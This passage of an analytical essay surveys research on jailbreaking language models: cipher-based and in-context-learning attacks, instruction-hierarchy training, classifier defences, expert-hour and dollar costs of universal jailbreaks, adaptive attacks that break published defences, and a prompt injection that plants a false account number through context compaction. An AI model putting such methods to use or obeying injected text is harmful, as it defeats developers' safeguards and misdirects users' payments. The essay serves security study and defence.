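| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 |

Codes of medium difficulty worked best, because the model recognised and refused requests in codes that were too easy and wrote nonsense when the code was too hard. More capable models could handle harder codes, and the difficulty that worked best on them was also higher. In a smaller comparison on 35 requests, the most capable model in a family also had the highest peak attack success rate. Huang and colleagues concluded that developers should treat advanced capabilities themselves as a vulnerability.

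In the full results, GPT-4o resisted attacks slightly better than the smaller GPT-4o mini, even though it faced more codes, and Claude 3 Opus resisted better than Claude 3 Haiku. To save money, Huang and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on the cheaper models, so they may have underestimated how vulnerable the expensive ones were. Their results show that a model has to be capable enough to learn a code before anyone can attack it with that code, but not that capable models are easier to attack overall.

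Huang and colleagues suggest that translating the code takes up so much of the model's limited computation that it becomes worse at everything else, including noticing harmful requests. In support, they found that scores on a standard multiple-choice exam fell as the code got harder. But a harder code also looks less like anything in the model's safety training, which could produce the same pattern of refusals.

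A filter also needs to be able to read the code. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs and outputs, the attack's success rate fell by only 9 percentage points, and the filter blocked 12% of harmless requests. As the filter, Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked almost everything, including 96% of harmless requests. A filter running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself blocked no harmless requests, but it lowered the success rate by only 10 points and tripled the number of calls to the model.

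### Involuntary in-context learning

Newer models resist the original form of these attacks much better. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a few harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form, and it never complied. When they presented the same examples as an abstract pattern to complete, it complied 58% of the time. Training had apparently taught the model to resist a familiar kind of prompt, but not to resist in-context learning of harmful behaviour in general.

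Both researchers work for Adversa AI, a security vendor that benefits when such attacks attract attention. Their most striking result, a 100% success rate on GPT-5.4, comes from 50 attempts using five requests. On 20 requests from a standard test set, a version of the attack with ten examples succeeded in only 24% of attempts, and eight of the requests never succeeded. Requests for harassment succeeded 75% of the time and requests for violence 2%.

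In a survey of ten OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 complied in about 15% of attempts, GPT-4o in about 14%, GPT-5.1 in 4% and GPT-5.4 in under 2%. The other six never complied, including all three "pro" models and GPT-5 mini, the smallest model in the survey. A patient attacker can still succeed against a model that rarely complies, since at least one attempt worked on three of the five requests for GPT-5.4 and on all five for GPT-4o.

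Adversa AI's follow-up, *100 AI Models against IICL attack*, tested ten variants of the attack on models from 17 families. It counted the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two entries, for a total of 100. Thirty-six entries never complied. Seven of eight Claude models resisted every variant, and the exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, complied in 56% of attempts with the variant that worked best on it. The three Mistral models complied 98% of the time on average. Among xAI's models, the best variant's success rate fell from 100% on Grok 3 to 16% on Grok 4 and 4% on Grok 4.1 Fast.

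Capability doesn't explain this ranking. Mistral Large and Qwen 3.5 397B ranked at opposite ends despite having similar numbers of parameters. Reasoning seems to help models resist attacks, since entries with reasoning on complied in 9.2% of attempts and those with it off in 39.4%. However, some of the comparisons paired different models, and Tencent's reasoning model complied more often than its non-reasoning counterpart.

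The follow-up also reports that many-shot jailbreaking now succeeds only 1.6% of the time. But it describes the attack as using 20 or more examples, so its test may have used far fewer than the 256 that worked on Claude 2.0.

Several of the detailed results are unreliable. GPT-5.4 complied in under 2% of attempts in the earlier survey but in 66% in the follow-up. The follow-up gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a success rate of 88% in one passage and 4% in another. GPT-5.4 may look worse than related models partly because the follow-up tested it directly, but reached most models through an intermediary that may have filtered some requests. An automated judge scored the answers, and a second automated judge agreed with it 98% of the time, but nobody had checked a sample by hand.

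### Programs or lucky inputs

All these attacks can more reasonably be called programs than Best-of-N can, because the attacker starts from an ability the model is known to have. Their results are still mixed on the four tests for telling a program from a lucky input.

| Test | Many-shot | Bijection learning | Involuntary in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Passes if the examples are varied | Partly, since many requests need several codes | Passes for some requests, fails for others |
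| Combination | Mixed | Not shown | Mixed |
| Predictability | Good on average | Good on average | Poor |
| Explanation | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Many-shot jailbreaking does best on the payload, because an attacker could reuse one set of examples for many requests. Examples covering several kinds of harm worked about as well on a kind they left out, although examples of a single kind did not. With bijection learning, the attacker can put any request into the code, but success still depends partly on luck. Trying several codes at least doubled the success rate of a single attempt on every model.

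Combining attacks is less dependable. Adding another handwritten jailbreak made the many-shot attack stronger at every length. An optimised suffix helped a lot when there were no examples but much less when there were many. Polyakov and Kuznetsov tried several additions to get longer answers from GPT-5.4, testing each version only once. Two additions that worked separately failed together.

An attacker can use the many-shot formula to forecast how many examples an attack will need, which is the kind of control an exploit writer wants. But the formula predicts only the average result over many requests. Involuntary in-context learning is much harder to predict, as the range of results for GPT-5.4 shows. Randomness in the model's token choices doesn't seem to cause this range, because changing the amount of randomness made no significant difference.

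No one has fully explained any of the three attacks. Anil and colleagues showed that power laws arise in simplified versions of *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier match in the text and copy what followed it. They didn't test whether induction heads make the attack work in a real model. The explanations for the other two attacks are also based on the models' outputs, not their internal activity.

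### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger models were not easier to attack in general, as they should have been if capability itself made models vulnerable. They trained models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters to sort text, for example into spam and ordinary email, then searched for suffixes that turned right answers into wrong ones.

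The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time but a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one about a fiftieth of its size. On comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. But among models that already had safety training, larger ones refused harmful requests more reliably under attack.

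Howe and colleagues also trained models on successful attacks. Larger models learned more from each example, although training them took more computing power. Attackers still had the advantage at every size they studied. When a defender doubled the computing power used for this training, the attacker could keep the same success rate without doubling its own. The advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually disappear.

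*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with three sizes of a Qwen model. Larger models took more computing power to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily increase to the same degree, and the benefit depended on the type of attack. Both papers count against the broad claim that a more capable model is easier to attack by any method. Neither disproves the link that Anil and colleagues found, because searching for a suffix is different from teaching a model through examples.

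### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also try to control whose instructions the model learns from. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. It proposed training models to prioritize instructions by their source, much like the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec.

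Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. The order is system, developer, user and tool. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the set of responses that the i-th source would accept. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if any response belongs to both sets, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

Suppose a developer forbids the model to reveal a number. If a user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French. If the user asks for the number, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the user's request.

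Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5 mini the rule. They chose easy tasks that ordinary code could grade, such as keeping a password secret. Another model wrote conflicting instructions and revised them to exploit GPT-5 mini's current weaknesses. Some tasks looked forbidden but were allowed, so GPT-5 mini couldn't earn its reward by refusing everything.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
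|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Score on graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Score on competition mathematics | 93% | 94% |
| Responses preferred to those of an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers could revise their attempts and earned bonuses for succeeding. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 before training, but succeeded less often. The model also became more resistant to kinds of attack that were not in the training data, which partly addresses the worry that such training only teaches models to memorise attacks.

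The defence is still incomplete. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the improved one, the attacker's success rate rose steadily. Most of their evidence also comes from OpenAI's own model, and some comes from the company's internal tests. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on an internal test of prompt injection, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test.

Other work tries to strengthen the ranking. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses models' reasoning ability for defense by training them to reason about how the user's instructions relate to the system prompt before they answer. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds signals inside the model that mark how far to trust each token, instead of relying only on tags in the text. These signals might help with the role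 confusion that Ye and colleagues found, where a text's style outweighed its tag.

Ranking also makes the surrounding software more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust a privileged tag will be influenced more by any text that carries it. If the software puts a stranger's text under that tag, the training helps the attacker.

### More capable or less well defended

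Two commercial models usually differ in both capability and defences. Huang and colleagues compared products with different safety training, and Adversa AI's follow-up compared products from many companies. We can't tell from either comparison how much of a difference in vulnerability comes from in-context learning.

The Claude 2.0 experiment comes closer, because its models varied in size but belonged to one family and had all been trained with reinforcement learning. It supports a link between learning quickly from examples and being vulnerable to harmful ones. Guo and colleagues instead changed how one model handled conflicting instructions and left its science and mathematics scores almost unchanged, which shows that a model can become harder to attack without becoming much less capable. They didn't measure how well it still learned from examples, so they can't rule out some loss of that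 ability.

In the many-shot formula, these effects could offset each other at a particular prompt length. The imaginary model with C = 10 and α = 0.5 has a 54% chance of giving a harmful answer after 256 examples. Suppose its successor learns faster, with α = 0.6, but the developer also raises C to about 17.4. The successor then has the same 54% chance at 256 examples. It looks better defended in any shorter test, but it is more vulnerable to longer prompts. Testers can't separate the two changes using a single success rate, so they would need to measure each model at several prompt lengths.

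Results from one attack may also be a poor predictor of results from another. Claude 3 Haiku never complied in Adversa AI's 250 attempts at involuntary in-context learning, but bijection learning had succeeded against it on 82% of requests.

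## What an attack costs against a defended model

An attacker needs only one method that works, so a model can resist most attacks and still be cheap to attack. Whether language models are cheap to program depends on four costs:

1. *Finding* a method that gets the model to comply.
2. *Changing the payload*, so that the method works for a different request.
3. *Moving* the method to another model.
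4. *Replacing* the method after the developer blocks it.

If attackers program the model, the first attack should take a lot of work and later ones little. Someone who has learned how a machine responds can write a second program for it much faster than the first, and much of that knowledge should still apply after a patch or on a similar machine. If attackers stumble on lucky inputs, each success needs a fresh search and should take about as much work as the last one.

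The payload is the weakest test of the two views, because Zou and colleagues' search produced suffixes that worked with many requests. The effort needed to move or replace a method is a better test.

### Expert hours

Most measurements concern the first cost. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests developers' safeguards by looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found one for every system it had tested.

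They compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one. But breaking the earlier system meant finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while breaking the later one meant developing a new jailbreak. Making known methods fail is a real improvement, but the comparison doesn't show that inventing a new one became 40 times harder.

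The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) put it at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found that general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Its staff think the developer's investment in defences matters much more.

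In 2026, experts at AISI still needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

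These are hours of specialist work, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The handful of attempts that Kang and colleagues needed in 2023 would no longer be enough against the best-defended systems.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed trials of one defence as it developed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about harmful and permitted content.

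*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes what happened when people attacked successive versions of a defended model. The attackers wanted a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it made the model answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

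| Version | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours |
| A cheaper, two-stage version of the second | 569,000 | 5 | None | None found |

The final system also reads the main model's internal activity. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in over 1,700 hours of trying. It flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original classifiers, and it needs much less computing power than the versions in between. These improvements matter because developers may drop a defence that customers find annoying or expensive.

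The trend is encouraging, but the numbers behind it are small. At the first version's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four serious vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The 100-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak. Anthropic also changed the questions and bounties for the third version. For the later versions, it counted a universal jailbreak only if its answers were about as detailed as an unprotected model's, which may be a harder standard.

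Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so "None" doesn't mean that nobody could do it. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The classifiers have made the initial work of finding an attack hard for most people, but a well-equipped team can still succeed.

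### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding attacks by random search. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them automatically. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

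| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. One might still exist, because a thousand failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

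The omission matters for GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's report on the model, writes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported. The two results are compatible, since Timm and colleagues tested fixed combinations on the released model, while AISI's experts could adjust their attacks as they went.

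In the technical results, $58 buys a jailbreak that works on Grok 4.5 in at least one area. Even the experts' combinations included no universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI describes as a "reusable key", for biology on that model. The results therefore don't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for a jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area.

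On Grok 4.5, expert guidance raised the share of universal combinations from about 6% to 77%. The experts succeeded most in the areas where random search also did best, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improved attacks on the same weak points instead of finding new ones. The gain looks like good evidence for the programming view, since knowledge of the techniques would matter much less if success were mainly luck. But part of it came from leaving out techniques that did nothing or made an attack worse, and someone can learn which techniques to avoid without knowing why the others work.

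### Changing the payload

Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, a new request in the same area takes almost no extra work, but each answer may be worse than the model could normally give. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions while using two attacks that had beaten the early classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

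But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most effective attack on three classifier-protected Claude models reduced their capabilities by less than 5%.

Changing to a different area takes more work. Most of the universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found at random worked in only one area, though many of the experts' combinations worked in three or more. A jailbreak can therefore behave like a program that accepts any payload of one kind but fails on other kinds. This may be due more to the defences than to the attack, since developers protect some areas much better than others.

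### Moving and replacing a method

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public attacks they collected because they expected developers to have blocked the exact texts. In their view, "What transfers is the underlying mechanism", and a new version of it can work where the published wording fails. They didn't report how the original wording performed, so the advantage of rewriting remains an assumption. The rewritten attacks did break two companies' models without being adjusted for either.

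The same techniques failed completely on the other two models. An attacker can adapt a method to a weakly defended model with little extra work, but may have to start again on a strongly defended one. On the programming view, knowledge should carry over between similar machines, and models with very different defences may not be similar enough.

Attackers have sometimes not needed to replace a method because nobody patched it. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites a simple phrase that overrode developers' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. Patches can also be narrow. The experts' combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other area they included at least as many on Grok 4.5.

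The evidence is harder to interpret when developers block a working method. Before GPT-5.6 came out, AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks and expected further testing to reveal similar ones. If the later jailbreaks were variations on the first, attackers were reusing what they had learned, as the programming view predicts. The search view fits better if each one took as long to find as the first. A time of "within hours" is consistent with both views. A direct test would be to time the same experts on one model before and after a patch, and compare them with experts who had never seen the model.

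### Banning one idiom

In his paper on weird machines, Dullien compared a defence that stops only one way of attacking a flaw to "blacklisting a particular programming language idiom". He predicted that attackers, like programmers who can't use a familiar construction, would usually find another way to write the same program, unless the construction was both important and unavoidable. Finding another way takes work, but the attacker may have to do it only once for a given target. Dullien preferred defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program, however the attacker programmed the weird machine.

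Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, provide a broad test of the first part of this prediction. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers, usually because they had tested a fixed collection of old attacks or an automated search not designed for the defence. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker that could adapt:

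- *Gradient search*, the method Zou and colleagues used to find suffixes.
- *Reinforcement learning*, which trains one language model to attack another.
- *Evolutionary search*, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts.
- *People*, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

They didn't use every attacker on every defence. The table shows the results for the automated ones.

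| Type of defence | Number tested | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden checks | 2 | 95% for one, every attempt for the other |

The human attackers together beat every challenge they faced. Automated search beat only 69% of a selected set of challenges. Hundreds of people working at once can show that a defence fails, but their combined success doesn't measure how hard an average attacker would have to work.

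Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked when a defence added instructions to the prompt, so attackers hardly needed new methods. One of the hidden checks fits Dullien's prediction better. Search beat it 76% of the time with no information about how it worked. After the researchers gave the attacking model full details of the check, the model soon found a way to avoid triggering it, and success rose to 95%.

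These failures aren't evidence for the programming view over the search view, because a large supply of lucky inputs would also defeat a narrow defence. The more distinctive part of Dullien's prediction is that an attacker has to do the work of getting round a defence only once. Nasr and colleagues didn't measure this. They deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and say they weren't trying to find out how hard any particular defence was to break. Some of their attackers also saw a detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not.

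Developers can block familiar attack techniques. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, covered four families of automated attack using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

Anthropic's classifiers are closer to the defence Dullien recommended, since they check the content of an exchange instead of only checking for a known trick. They can stop an answer whatever method produced it, though they don't detect weird states. This may help explain why they have resisted attacks better than most of the defences Nasr and colleagues broke. Checking content works best when the output is recognisably dangerous, whereas in a prompt injection the forbidden action may be an ordinary payment or email.

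### Injection without a jailbreak

Such an attacker may not have to find a jailbreak. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose permissions come from the user's request, a form of confinement outside the model. When a conversation gets too long, the agent's software replaces earlier parts with a summary written by a model, a step called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the software presented this summary as a message from the user.

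In a test by Fei and colleagues, the user gave an agent the account number for paying the rent. The agent later read an attacker's notice that stated a different account number as plain information and contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay. The new permissions allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one program wrote them and in 59% when another did. When the permissions were taken only from the user's own words, neither program ever allowed that payment.

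The models that wrote the summaries were good at marking injected instructions as suspicious, but a false account number looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove that no system given only the text can distinguish a perfect forgery from the record it imitates. To start, then, the attacker has to do little more than write a plausible notice, and can change the payload by changing a number.

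In 40 attacked test runs with the repaired software, no attacker achieved anything. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so the design of the repair is better evidence that it works than the count is. The repair makes attacks harder by removing a route to the payment tool, which doesn't require the model to get better at spotting lies.

### Whether a higher cost is enough

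Defenders can reply that a lock doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Developers monitor their services and ban people who misuse them, so an attacker can't always keep trying until something works. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability q. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The attackers of Anthropic's first classifiers found one serious vulnerability for about every 53,000 queries. If one failed query in a thousand led to a ban, an attacker would have less than a 2% chance of finding a vulnerability with a single account, and would lose about 53 accounts on average before succeeding. Bans would especially hinder Best-of-N, since it relies on many attempts. They would do less to stop someone with a reliable universal jailbreak, who needs few attempts and may look like an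 ordinary customer.

The ban rate in this example is hypothetical, and how much bans help depends on how easily attackers can get new accounts. Attackers can also practise on an open-weight model, where nobody is monitoring them. Bans work poorly against prompt injection because the attacker plants text for someone else's agent to read and may have no account to ban.

Attackers can also switch to another model. FAR.AI's announcement describes a race between an attacker who tries one model after another and the security staff who might notice. If a weakly defended model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, better defences on the others may only change which company's model the attacker uses. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls guardrails "modestly effective" on models that companies host themselves, and expects sophisticated users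 to turn to open models.

But the most capable models are often the best defended, and a delay can be valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning that a dangerous capability exists and malicious users getting easy access to it. Williams-King and colleagues add that defenders can't stay ahead while new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences, so they have to change that balance, usually by investing heavily at the start. The classifiers suggest that this is possible for a few well-defined dangers, though it would be much harder for every rule a developer might want a model to follow.

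### The price of ordinary exploits

Conventional exploits aren't always easy to replace either. The payload is easy to change, but a patch may make the exploit useless, and attacking a different program usually requires a different bug. The general technique lasts much longer. Return-oriented programming survived the repair of many individual flaws, much as Timm and colleagues expect the mechanism of a jailbreak to outlast its wording. So the difficulty of replacing an attack doesn't by itself show that the attack wasn't a program.

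The cost of finding the next bug is also changing, because language models can do some of the work, as one did for Cohen and Fogel. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling at least every eight months and had passed an hour of expert work. The Decoder reported that in AISI's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos at cyber attacks. In one test, both models failed at ordinary IT steps before they reached the industrial part of the target. These tests didn't measure the cost of a finished exploit, so they don't show whether a jailbreak is now cheaper than an exploit.

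Jailbreaking a model can now reduce the work needed to exploit software. AISI spent six hours developing a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that also worked when the model carried out long cyber tasks as an agent. Someone who can't write an exploit could use such a jailbreak to get a model's help with one, then reuse the jailbreak for the next target. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix bugs first, but Rescorla thinks attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time.
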